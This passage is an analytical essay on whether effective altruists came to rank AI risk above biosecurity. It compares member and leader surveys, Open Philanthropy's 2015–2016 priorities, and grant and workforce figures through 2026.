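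These results count against the claim that AI overtook biosecurity after 2020. Members already rated AI higher in 2018 and 2019, and the gap was smallest almost three years into the pandemic. Nothing suggests that the order changed in between, since AI's own rating was rising throughout.

Ratings also hide differences that appear as soon as people have to divide a budget. A follow-up survey of about 600 members, which ran from December 2023 to January 2024, asked for percentages:

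| Cause | Mean preferred share |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
| AI risk | 23.2% |
| Farmed animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Existential risks other than AI | 16.0% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |

Biosecurity has no separate row and shares the 16.0% with nuclear war and every other existential risk except AI. Even if members meant all of it for biosecurity, AI would get almost one and a half times as much. If they meant half of it for biosecurity, which is only a guess, AI would get about three times as much, close to the leaders' ratio. More engaged members gave AI a larger share, and global health a smaller one, than less engaged members did.

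People can rate two problems almost equally and still want very different shares for them, because they can call both near-top priorities. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that reads out forum posts, describes a survey in which 30 people chose as many "key priorities" for effective altruism as they liked. Twenty-six chose preventing an AI catastrophe and 25 chose preventing a biological one. Nearly all of them took both problems seriously, but these answers don't show how they would split a budget. Someone who wanted to spend ten times as much on AI as on biological risks could have chosen both.

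The newest edition, *EA Survey 2024*, ranks AI and global health highest, followed by biosecurity and animal welfare. It names AI and animal welfare, but not biosecurity, as causes that have risen since the previous survey. This suggests that AI has pulled ahead of biosecurity again since the near tie of 2022.

Members did change their minds about AI and global poverty. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys, and the 2019 survey found that 57% of members who had switched causes had moved away from global poverty. A longtime member may correctly remember AI catching up with the movement's favourite cause, but that cause was global poverty, not engineered pandemics.

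### Leaders since 2023

The Centre for Effective Altruism later held the Meta Coordination Forum for people who work on the movement itself, for example by recruiting members, running conferences or funding such projects. Of the 45 people asked, 41 responded to its 2023 survey, most of them in early August, and 38 answered the question on causes. On average, those 38 wanted 47% of the community's resources to go towards reducing existential risk from advanced AI and 12% towards reducing existential risk from pandemics and biotechnology.

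These figures are higher than AI's 28% in 2020, but they aren't directly comparable because the question had changed. In 2019 and 2020, leaders could set aside part of the budget for community building and research on priorities. In 2023 the organisers asked about that part separately, then asked what all the work should ultimately serve, so recruiting AI researchers would count towards AI. To compare the years, one can exclude community building and priorities research from the earlier budgets and rescale the rest to 100%. In 2020 the rest was 77% of the budget, so AI's share rises from 28% to about 36%.

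| Leader survey | AI | Biosecurity | AI's lead in percentage points | AI as a multiple of biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019, rescaled | about 38% | about 11% | about 26 | 3.3 |
| 2020, rescaled | 36% | 12% | 25 | 3.1 |
| August 2023 | 47% | 12% | 35 | 3.9 |

On this basis, biosecurity's share hardly changed in four years, while AI's rose by about ten percentage points after 2020. The gap between them widened both in percentage points and as a ratio.

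Part of the increase comes from the list of options. The 2020 survey had separate rows for scientific research and for other causes, which together received 7%, and the 2023 question had neither. Removing those as well would raise the 2020 figures to 40% for AI and 13% for biosecurity, so AI's lead would still have grown, but by less. The guests also differed between the two years. Rescaling assumes that leaders in 2020 would have divided community building's share among the causes in proportion to what they gave each one. The organisers advised against giving the percentages much weight, because the guests weren't experts in comparing causes and had answered quickly.

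Leaders also disagreed much more about AI than about biosecurity. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, was 18 percentage points for AI and 6 for biosecurity. If the answers followed a bell curve, about two thirds of leaders would have given AI between 29% and 65%, and biosecurity between 6% and 18%. The bottom of the AI range is still higher than the top of the biosecurity range.

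Governments already spend heavily on biosecurity, so a leader who wanted the world as a whole to spend more on pandemics could still prefer to give biosecurity a small share of this community's budget and AI most of it. One respondent hoped that people in pandemic preparedness would work more closely with established institutions, which could then do valuable work without drawing on the movement's scarce money and staff.

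The series is harder to follow after that. Twenty-five people answered the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, which focused on funding needs, useful skills and the value of different hires. The forum post *Survey of AI safety* grew partly out of disagreements over how the AI safety community was dividing its own resources, so it mainly covers the balance within AI.

The 2023 survey also asked how far respondents' organisations deferred to others when setting priorities, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average was 2.1 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and 4.4 for Open Philanthropy. Because the forty respondents took many of their cues from the same funder, their answers are weaker evidence than forty independent opinions would be. Open Philanthropy had once put biosecurity ahead of AI.

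## Open Philanthropy's decision to put biosecurity first in 2015

In March 2015 Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first among the catastrophic risks it might work on, and put AI in a group of four second priorities. This is the clearest known case of a longtermist funder placing biosecurity above AI. About six months later the two causes ranked equally, and by May 2016 AI ranked higher.

Open Philanthropy was then part of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was still deciding which causes to fund. Its staff used "global catastrophic risk" for anything that could change humanity's long-term course for the worse, from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to extinction. This definition is much broader than existential catastrophe and gives more weight to pandemics that most people would survive.

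### Berger's order of 2014

In 2014, Alexander Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* listed three leading contenders in the order he would pick them if he had to choose that day: biosecurity, geoengineering and AI. Geoengineering is deliberate interference with the climate, and Berger wanted to fund research and rules for it, not to promote it.

He thought natural pandemics, especially flu, were the greatest current biological threat, and that new biotechnology could lead to greater ones later. The US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, but he knew of only one American foundation working in the field. A donor might therefore influence far more public money than they gave.

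Berger ranked AI third, but tentatively. He had done less research on it, wasn't confident that it belonged above some risks he had left out, and guessed that Open Philanthropy would spend less on it than on the other two. Most academic AI researchers did not see powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk, and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had not seen a rigorous public assessment that supported their lack of concern, and thought it could be valuable to fund one.

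Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and later its chief executive, wrote in a note within the same post that he considered AI more promising than Berger did, "to a fairly substantial degree". He thought the stakes were large enough to justify work with a fairly low chance of success, and he hoped to make AI a priority. He didn't say whether he would rank it above biosecurity. The 2014 ranking was therefore one staff member's provisional view, and a more senior colleague already thought it underrated AI.

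### The ranking of March 2015

The official ranking came in GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* on global catastrophic risks. The goal for the next six months was to be close to at least one "big bet", meaning a grant of $5 million or more, or a full-time hire. The highest priority was to hire someone for biosecurity. A public spreadsheet that accompanied the post gave each cause a priority number and some informal ratings, including these:

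| Cause | Priority | Risk level | Need for a full-time specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Very high |
| AI | 2 | High | Low |
| Geoengineering | 2 | Medium-high | Medium |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | Very low |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | High |
| Climate change, other than geoengineering | 4 | Medium-high | High |

The priority rankings did not match the risk levels. Geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the Sun that can damage power grids, had a medium-low risk level but shared second priority with AI. Nuclear weapons had a higher risk level than storms but a lower priority, because staff saw few suitable opportunities left to fund. Biosecurity and AI were the only causes on the list rated "high" risk.

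AI and biosecurity differed most in their need for a specialist. Open Philanthropy argued that biosecurity was unusually complicated for a donor, so a generalist looking across several causes would struggle with it. Governments already spent a great deal on biosecurity, so a grantmaker had to find the gaps and work out how to influence public budgets. Some projects would help against both natural outbreaks and future synthetic pathogens, but a programme focused on quick, visible results could neglect the longer-term danger. Possible grantees also ranged from local bodies to international organisations and private companies.

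Staff were also fairly convinced that biosecurity offered real opportunities. They couldn't predict how much new money the Ebola outbreak in West Africa would attract, but they would have been surprised if other funders soon paid for most of the promising work.

Open Philanthropy called the funding opportunities in AI "highly uncertain", compared with "relatively strong" ones in biosecurity, and planned to monitor AI. Few people worked on AI's risks, and Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, to pass on to researchers. This uncertainty was a good reason to rank AI lower as a place to spend the next dollar, but it had no bearing on how dangerous AI was.

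### Priority and danger

When Open Philanthropy compared the dangers, it called biosecurity the most threatening risk on the list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". It was comparing the probability of a massive global disruption to civilisation, which is a less severe outcome than extinction. That standard tends to favour biological risks, as in the 2008 survey, but Open Philanthropy still allowed that AI might be the greater threat.

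However, one detail in the spreadsheet suggests that staff may have thought a synthetic pandemic somewhat more likely than an extremely powerful AI with misaligned values. For each cause, they described a worst-case scenario and how likely it was in the next 100 years. They called the pandemic "highly uncertain but quite plausible" and the AI scenario "highly uncertain but plausible".

The word "quite" is weak evidence of a difference between the pandemic and AI scenarios. A reader of the GiveWell post asked why some of the other scenarios were labelled "somewhat conjunctive". Karnofsky replied that they required several specific events to happen together, and that in the most uncertain cases staff relied mostly on this to judge which risk was likelier. Neither the pandemic nor the AI scenario had that label, so staff evidently had little basis for a fine distinction between them.

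Open Philanthropy looked beyond extinction for a reason that Nick Beckstead, who had recently joined the staff, set out in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015). He distinguished catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions of people from those that kill everyone, and argued that the smaller kind could also ruin humanity's long-term prospects, because nobody understands the causes of recent scientific and social progress well enough to be sure that it would resume afterwards.

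To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people and a 0.5% chance of one that causes extinction. If civilisation would never fully recover from 5% of the smaller pandemics, they add another 0.5 percentage points (10% × 5%) to the existential risk, and a funder who counted only extinction would miss half of the total.

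Counting disasters with survivors strengthens the case for biosecurity relative to AI, as it does in Lewis's later comparison. Beckstead considered AI a possible exception to his argument, and he associated the narrower focus on extinction with the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. Some of the difference between Open Philanthropy's ranking and Bostrom's may therefore come from which disasters they counted, rather than from disagreement about how likely those disasters were.

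### How AI drew level

Open Philanthropy's view of AI was already changing when it published the March ranking. Staff had been investigating why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They paused that work when they learned the Future of Life Institute was holding a conference on the subject in January 2015, and sent two people to it. An open letter after the conference persuaded them that a wide range of experts saw real risks and thought useful research could begin.

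In March, the main remaining doubt was whether AI still needed money after Musk's gift. Karnofsky recalled in his *Open Philanthropy Project Update*, published on 17 September 2015, that at the time of the March post "we hadn't determined how to prioritize this cause". Open Philanthropy had put AI second partly as a placeholder until it knew more.

Staff soon decided that the Future of Life Institute's research programme could use more money than Musk had provided. They spent a lot of time investigating it and recommended a grant of about $1.2 million. Karnofsky later thought they had spent too much time on the investigation, and that some of it should have gone into the search for a biosecurity specialist. Within months of the March ranking, work on AI, the second-ranked cause, was taking staff time from biosecurity.

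After the grant, Open Philanthropy raised AI's priority. In March it had thought the AI field too small to occupy a specialist, but by September interest was growing so quickly that it thought AI might need one too, and a contractor had begun to study the field in more depth. The September post listed two top priorities for the next six months, finding a biosecurity hire and investigating AI, without ranking one above the other.

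Karnofsky seems to have seen this as a real change of mind. According to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, he said he had previously "misjudged" the importance of AI risk and hoped to be quicker to recognise the next cause that promising. The paper links his new view to the open letter and Bostrom's book.

### The plans for 2016

AI moved ahead in the next annual plan. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, gave the two causes different kinds of commitment:

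| | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "A major priority for 2016" | One of three "other major focus areas" |
| Specialist | Daniel Dewey, full time | A full-time programme officer, due to start soon |
| Senior generalists | Karnofsky and Beckstead, for a significant part of their time | None named |
| Grant target for the year | None | At least $10 million |

In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky described a larger "bet" on AI than on any other focus area that year. He measured the bet in senior staff time, which he considered the scarcer resource, and said that it might not mean more funding. Open Philanthropy had more money than its staff could spend well, and AI offered few grants ready to make, so the bottom row alone makes it look as if biosecurity was still first.

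Karnofsky expected the focus on AI to leave him and Beckstead less time to choose new causes and improve the organisation's methods. Open Philanthropy set no target for scientific research in 2016, partly because AI was taking up senior staff time.

Karnofsky justified the choice by saying that AI stood out "unusually strongly" on importance, neglectedness and tractability, much the same three factors that 80,000 Hours used. In the companion post he guessed that a globally catastrophic AI accident did not have "a high overall likelihood", given the precautions people would take. But he was impressed by the size of the stakes, including the benefits if AI went well, and by how few funders were working on the problem.

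He also made an exception for pandemics when he compared AI with other events that could transform the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he gave at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. He doubted most other candidates, such as radically cheaper energy, were much more likely in that period, but called pandemics the major exception.

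This doesn't mean that he thought pandemics were more dangerous than AI. He was comparing the chance of a pandemic, without saying how severe, with the arrival of a technology that he expected to be good on the whole. The 2015 and 2016 orders were both decisions about where a small staff could do the most good, not rankings of danger.

Karnofsky worried that he was reasoning in an "echo chamber", because his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community tended to reinforce his view of AI. 80,000 Hours, which gave AI its highest score that year, belonged to that community and had taken its scoring method from Open Philanthropy. Both organisations' rankings are evidence that longtermists were putting AI first by 2016, but because of these ties they are not independent evidence that it deserved first place.

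### Zabel's comparison of 2017

Claire Zabel (2017), who worked at Open Philanthropy, said in a talk at an effective altruism conference that, compared with AI, biosecurity "seems like a smaller risk to me". She was discussing biological disasters that could threaten civilisation's long-term future, which she thought would have to kill or severely harm a larger proportion of humanity than either world war or the 1918 flu. Her comparison is more direct than the 2015 ranking or the plans for 2016, which did not settle which risk Open Philanthropy's staff thought was greater.

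Like Lewis three years later, Zabel was encouraging people to take up biosecurity, so she had a reason to present the danger as large. She gave no probabilities, and warned that people had thought about the subject much less, and for a shorter time, than about AI. Open Philanthropy gave high priority to preventing such disasters, but she expected it might change this as it learned more.

She also explained why the two problems call for different work:

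- If AI develops well, it could greatly increase human abilities and wellbeing. In biosecurity, the best outcome is that nothing happens.
- More of the biological danger comes from people who intend harm. Zabel considered deliberate attacks the largest risk, laboratory accidents a smaller one and natural outbreaks smaller still.
- A few laboratories might lead the development of AI, whereas millions of people might eventually be able to make a destructive pathogen.
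- Defenders can develop some protections, such as vaccines and drugs, without the cooperation of anyone who might carry out an attack.

Zabel saw many biosecurity projects that effective altruists could take on with a good chance of progress, and very few people doing them.

Zabel's ranking of biological threats also shows how the programme's focus had shifted since 2014. Berger had called natural pandemics the greatest current threat, and his case for biosecurity relied partly on ordinary outbreaks. Zabel set such outbreaks aside and still called the field a high priority. The biosecurity cause that Open Philanthropy put first in 2015 therefore covered more than the engineered pandemics that longtermists usually compare with AI.

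Biosecurity remained a major programme after it lost first place. An Open Philanthropy officer named both biosecurity and AI as priorities in a 2017 essay for the journal *Health Security*. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky listed both among four major focus areas and expected to continue them much as before. Biosecurity received about twice as much in grants as AI in 2016, but AI continued to get more attention from senior staff, including Karnofsky.

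A year later, Zabel wrote in her *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)* that biosecurity was a much larger field than AI safety but might still neglect the very worst disasters, a point Lewis later made too. Open Philanthropy was considering expanding its biosecurity team, but she was not yet sure which careers in the field to recommend.

### Was this a reversal?

AI overtook biosecurity in Open Philanthropy's stated priorities for its own work. It was behind in March 2015, level in September and ahead in the plans for 2016. The measure is reasonably consistent because Open Philanthropy made all three statements and used "priority" each time to mean how staff would spend their time.

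Biosecurity probably dropped down the list partly because its main task was finished. Open Philanthropy's top priority in 2015 was to hire a biosecurity specialist, and a candidate had accepted the job by the time Karnofsky published the 2016 plans. But Open Philanthropy had also found a specialist for AI by then, and Karnofsky and Beckstead still chose to add a significant part of their own time to AI. They made no similar commitment to biosecurity.

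Open Philanthropy had fully reversed its 2015 decision to put biosecurity first by May 2016 at the latest, when Karnofsky repeated in a background post that AI would be a major priority that year. This was almost four years before COVID-19 spread around the world.

There is no comparable evidence that Open Philanthropy's staff reversed their view of which risk was more dangerous. In 2015 they rated both risks as high and said that AI might be the greater threat, and in 2017 Zabel judged that it was. Her colleagues may have become more worried about AI in between, but none of these documents shows that they ever clearly considered biology the greater danger.

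## Where the money and the people went

Between 2017 and 2019, effective altruists gave about as much money to biosecurity as to AI, although more than four times as many of them worked on AI. By 2024, the largest funder was giving AI more than five times as much as biosecurity. Of the four measures, actual allocation best supports the claim that AI overtook biosecurity, but only if one counts money and not people.

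### Todd's estimate for 2019

Todd estimated that the movement's donors were giving about $40 million a year to AI and $41 million to biosecurity in 2019. Each sum was about a tenth of the $416 million that went to all causes, while global health received 44%. He made the estimates in early 2020 and called them extremely rough. He worked as follows:

1. He took Open Philanthropy's grants to each cause from its public database, averaged them over 2017 to 2019, and made some minor adjustments. A single year would have been misleading, because the grants are few and large and often cover three years or more. Open Philanthropy accounted for about $260 million a year across all causes.
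2. He added about $30 million a year for other donors to longtermist causes and community building. To get this figure he tallied the medium-sized donors he knew of and rounded up, then divided the money among causes according to his impressions.
3. He left out donors who don't give explicitly as effective altruists. Otherwise he might have had to include billions of dollars from elsewhere, some of it for pandemic prevention.

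Todd's figures are too imprecise for biosecurity's $1 million lead over AI to be meaningful. If he had assigned $2 million of the other donors' money to AI instead of biosecurity, AI would have been ahead.

### A few large grants

The average also depends on a handful of grants. These are four large ones that Open Philanthropy made in the period:

| Grant | Cause | Total | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
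| OpenAI, 2017 | AI | $30 million | 3 years | $10 million |
| Georgetown University, 2019 | AI policy | $55 million | 5 years | $11 million |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2017 | Biosecurity | $16 million | 3 years | $5.3 million |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2019 | Biosecurity | $20.2 million | 3 years | $6.7 million |

The Georgetown grant launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that works largely on AI, and was larger than Todd's annual figure for the whole AI cause. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, put Open Philanthropy's 2019 grants at over $200 million in total, so about a quarter of the year's money went to this think tank. The second Johns Hopkins grant paid for policy research, communications and a programme for young biosecurity professionals (Open Philanthropy, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health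 Security*, 2019).

If Todd counted the Georgetown grant in full, it contributes $18 million a year to his three-year average for AI, and all other AI funding comes to only $22 million a year. If the two causes otherwise received their average amounts in 2019, $22 million for AI and $41 million for biosecurity, counting the whole grant in that year puts AI ahead by $77 million to $41 million, while spreading it over its intended five years puts AI behind by $33 million to $41 million. Todd's averaging reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because he spread a grant meant to last five years over only three.

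The result also depends on what counts as work on each cause. Todd listed scientific research separately, at $22 million a year, and some biomedical research helps against pandemics.

| What is counted | AI | Biosecurity | AI as a multiple of biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's categories | $40 million | $41 million | 1.0 |
| Georgetown left out of AI | $22 million | $41 million | 0.5 |
| All scientific research added to biosecurity | $40 million | $63 million | 0.6 |
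| Both changes | $22 million | $63 million | 0.3 |

The last two rows count too much scientific research as biosecurity. Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy's early scientific investigations covered malaria, tuberculosis, life extension and substitutes for animal products, so much of the research money probably had little to do with catastrophic pandemics. Leaving out Georgetown is easier to defend when measuring spending on unaligned AI, because a think tank on technology and national security also studies many other things. Without Georgetown, biosecurity was receiving nearly twice as much as AI just before COVID-19. It had also received about twice as much in 2016.

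### The workforce

In the 2019 members' survey, people reported which problems they were currently working on. Among those who gave themselves the highest engagement rating, 18% of the answers were for AI and 4% for biosecurity. People could name several problems, so Todd scaled the answers to add up to 100%. He then multiplied these percentages by an estimated 2,360 highly engaged people, which gives roughly 430 working on AI and 96 on biosecurity.

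Todd later noticed that the estimate of about 2,300 people covered the top two levels of engagement, not just the top one. He had also checked the answers of people one level down and found them very similar, so 430 people in AI and 96 in biosecurity are still reasonable guesses for the wider group. For the top level alone, which probably had about a thousand people, the same percentages give 180 and 40. Either way, about four and a half people worked on AI for each one who worked on biosecurity.

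These counts include people who said they were working on a problem, whether or not it was their full-time job. A commenter noted that many of those counted under community building were volunteers who organised local groups in their spare time. This may be less true of AI and biosecurity, which are harder to work on in spare time.

### Adding money and people together

To compare whole portfolios, Todd put a price on people's time. He guessed that a year of an engaged person's work was worth $100,000 and added this to the donations:

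- AI: $40 million + 430 × $100,000 = $83 million
- Biosecurity: $41 million + 96 × $100,000 = about $51 million

AI then receives 13% of the movement's combined resources and biosecurity 8%, a ratio of 1.6.

A commenter thought Todd's figure of $100,000 was much too low and proposed closer to $400,000. He argued that the movement was short of talent, and that more than 20 of the people working directly on its problems could probably earn over $10 million a year if they tried to make money to donate. Presumably they believed their present work was worth more than that. Todd agreed that his figure was very uncertain, having already said it could be wrong by a factor of ten, but replied that the engaged group as a whole would probably earn and donate several times less per person than the smaller group the commenter had in mind. He preferred to look at money and people separately.

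| Value of one person-year | AI | Biosecurity | AI as a multiple of biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $44 million | $42 million | 1.1 |
| $100,000 | $83 million | $51 million | 1.6 |
| $400,000 | $212 million | $79 million | 2.7 |
| $1,000,000 | $470 million | $137 million | 3.4 |

Valuing each person's work at the commenter's $400,000 instead of $100,000 increases AI's lead over biosecurity from $32 million to $133 million. Biosecurity's share of all resources falls from 8% to 6% because so much of what it received was money rather than labor. With the smaller headcounts of 180 for AI and 40 for biosecurity, the ratio of AI's resources to biosecurity's is 1.3 at $100,000 per person and 2.0 at $400,000.

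AI's combined total is larger than biosecurity's if a person-year is valued at more than about $3,000. Any realistic value is higher than that, so on Todd's numbers the movement as a whole was already putting more into AI than into biosecurity before 2020, even though its donors were not giving more to AI. The totals may also count some work twice, because grants pay many of these people's salaries.

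### Does equal spending mean equal priority?

Biosecurity received about $427,000 for each engaged member who worked on it, and AI about $93,000. Much of the biosecurity money evidently paid for people and things outside the movement. Johns Hopkins already had a centre with experienced staff who could use $20 million. Biosecurity grants also pay for drugs and equipment, which cost more than desk research. Open Philanthropy's public grant list, *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, includes $2.3 million for an antiviral project at the drug company Exscientia and $3.43 million for SecureBio's work on detecting new pathogens.

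AI safety had nothing like this. A donor couldn't quickly spend $40 million a year on the 100 or so researchers the field had in about 2017, however important they were. In the plans for 2016, Karnofsky distinguished looking for the most outstanding causes from trying to move as much money as possible, and warned that the first could take a lot of staff time per dollar and lead to few grants. Todd described the longtermist causes as still building capacity and working out what to support, whereas global health was ready to spend.

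A funder can therefore give two causes equal amounts while thinking one of them much more important. The opposing view is that spending reveals priorities better than surveys do. In 2024, one commenter on Todd's estimates found it odd that Todd had treated the leaders' preferred shares as the ideal and the actual spending as a departure from it. The commenter wrote that what effective altruists did with their money gave "a very different picture" of their values, and he thought the leaders had lost much of their right to deference.

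He was defending global health, but the argument applies to biosecurity too. Leaders said in 2019 that AI should get about three times as much as biosecurity, but they didn't have to commit any money to say so. Open Philanthropy was spending its own money, and it gave the two causes the same amount. If leaders really thought AI was three times as deserving, one might expect some of that preference to appear in the grants.

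I'd expect it to appear in careers as well, though, and it does.

Choosing a job takes more commitment than filling in a survey, and the engaged members who had chosen between the two fields favoured AI by more than four to one. The grants reflect the priorities of very few people, since most of the money came from one funder. Judged by behaviour alone, the movement was split before 2020, because its main donor treated the two causes about equally while most members who chose between them went into AI.

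### From 2020 to 2025

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants* covers 107 grants and finds that the annual total rose by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021, after adjusting for inflation, though the trend explains only 42% of the variation from year to year. A similar calculation from the downloadable version of the database shows AI funding growing more slowly than biosecurity funding, by $3.1 million a year compared with $3.9 million. Most of the disagreement comes from how the grants were labeled. At one point the downloadable file listed just three grants under AI risk, while the website listed over a hundred. Many of the missing grants were probably in a broad "longtermism" category that grew by $8.8 million a year.

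In 2022 Open Philanthropy made at least $72 million in grants labelled as AI risk. The two largest were $14.5 million for projects on aligning deep learning systems and $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends. Jacco found in *Historical EA funding data* that Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants for AI had grown over about five years, while those for other areas had stayed roughly the same. The analysis was quick, and the database may have lacked as much as half of the 2025 grants for catastrophic risks.

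The funder's own totals are better evidence for recent years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives figures for both causes, which can be set beside Todd's average:

| Period | AI | Biosecurity | AI's lead | AI as a multiple of biosecurity | AI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 average, all donors | $40 million | $41 million | −$1 million | 1.0 | 49% |
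| 2024, Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $30 million | $138 million | 5.6 | 85% |
| 2025, Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $65 million | $286 million | 5.4 | 84% |

AI funding went from level with biosecurity funding to more than five times as much. Only the first row includes donors other than Open Philanthropy, but Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money in that row, so this difference can't explain a change of that size. Biosecurity grants in 2024 were lower than Todd's average for 2017 to 2019, even before adjusting for inflation.

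Between 2024 and 2025, AI grants grew by 109% and biosecurity grants by 117%, so the gap between them doubled in dollars but narrowed very slightly as a ratio. Both grew much faster than Coefficient Giving's total giving, which rose by over 50%, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Total giving exceeded $1 billion in 2025, of which about a third went to AI and about 6% to biosecurity.

### The expansion of 2026

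In September 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI by the end of the year, and had so far committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace, they would reach about $225 million for the year, and the ratio of AI to biosecurity funding would be 4.4. Dividing the two reported figures gives 6.7, but that compares twelve months of AI grants with about eight months of biosecurity grants. AI's lead has certainly grown in dollars but may well have shrunk as a ratio.

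Single grants still matter a great deal. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its $160 million grant to Resolution, a new organisation for research on aligning AI, was about as much as biosecurity had received in total that year. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These are commitments, so much of the money counted in 2026 will pay for work in later years.

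The ratio in dollars probably exaggerates how far Coefficient Giving's priorities have moved toward AI, because some of AI's larger budget reflects higher costs. In 2019 biosecurity had the more expensive projects, but the funder now encourages AI groups to ask for more computing power and for salaries high enough to compete for top talent.

Other funders have expanded as well. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field last updated on 1 November, lists these amounts for AI safety:

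| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders together | about $32 million | about $138 million |
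| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice because several of these funders give to one another, and many entries are best guesses. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because it adds $85 million from a general fund for catastrophic risks to $324 million from the AI fund. AI received 6.3 times as much as biosecurity in 2025 using the higher figure, and 5.0 times as much using the AI fund alone.

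Coefficient Giving's share of the listed AI money falls from 72% to 54% in a year, so AI spending is becoming somewhat less dependent on one funder's opinion. The independence is only partial, because Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026.

In 2025, when its main backer was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that fund allocated about $29 million to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, or nearly twelve times as much to AI. A donor with a different fortune and method of choosing grants therefore favoured AI even more strongly than Coefficient Giving did.

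### How many people work on each problem now

A member of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team counted about 160 people in the world whose full-time job in 2026 was reducing existential risk from biology. The count leaves out people who do this work part-time or contribute only indirectly. For comparison, he cited more than 200 organisations working on AI safety, a number he got from an AI model and checked with a colleague.

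If the AI organisations averaged five full-time staff each, which is only an assumption, they would employ 1,000 people, about six times as many as biosecurity. An average of three would make the ratio just under four to one, and an average of ten would make it more than twelve to one. We can't tell from these estimates whether AI's lead in people has grown since 2019, when it was 4.5 to one. The 2019 count of 96 people in biosecurity covered members of one movement who said they worked on the problem, while the current count of 160 covers anyone with a full-time job in a much narrower field.

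### Work that belongs to both causes

Some projects aim to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, and a funder can classify them as either AI or biosecurity work. Coefficient Giving invited biosecurity proposals in 2026 partly because AI could make it easier for attackers to develop new weapons. Its *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* lists "AI/biotech risk reduction" among the work it would fund, so these grants would presumably count as biosecurity.

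Elsewhere the same kind of work counts as AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million for eleven projects, including one at the California Institute of Technology that uses AI to detect dangerous proteins designed to resemble known threats. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme includes defences against biological threats, and Manifund counts the whole programme as AI safety. Manifund also counts BlueDot Impact's grants as AI safety, though BlueDot trains people for both fields. In *Trace*, Manifund's larger database of grants, an AI assigns most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that these labels may be inaccurate.

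Even a single funder's list can mix the two. Open Philanthropy's page of biosecurity grants includes $2.32 million for Global Shield, which campaigns on catastrophic risks in general, under the label of AI risk. Moving that sum to biosecurity would lower Coefficient Giving's 2025 ratio only from 5.4 to 5.2. Larger reclassifications matter more:

| Change to Coefficient Giving's 2025 figures | AI | Biosecurity | AI as a multiple of biosecurity |
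|---|---|---|---|
| None | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 5% of AI money moves to biosecurity | $333 million | $83 million | 4.0 |
| 20% of AI money moves to biosecurity | $281 million | $135 million | 2.1 |
| Half of biosecurity money moves to AI | $384 million | $33 million | 11.8 |

The percentages are invented, since Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a separate total for this work. Making the two causes equal would require moving $143 million, or 41% of the AI money, to biosecurity, and nothing in the named AI grants suggests that so much of it goes to biology. For 2017 to 2019, moving just over $500,000 a year from biosecurity to AI would have put AI ahead.

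The OpenAI Foundation could cause the largest shift in 2026. Its programme has expected spending of $250 million and covers biological defences, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Even if all of that money went to biological defences, adding Coefficient Giving's $150 million would bring biosecurity to $400 million, compared with $1 billion for AI from Coefficient Giving alone.
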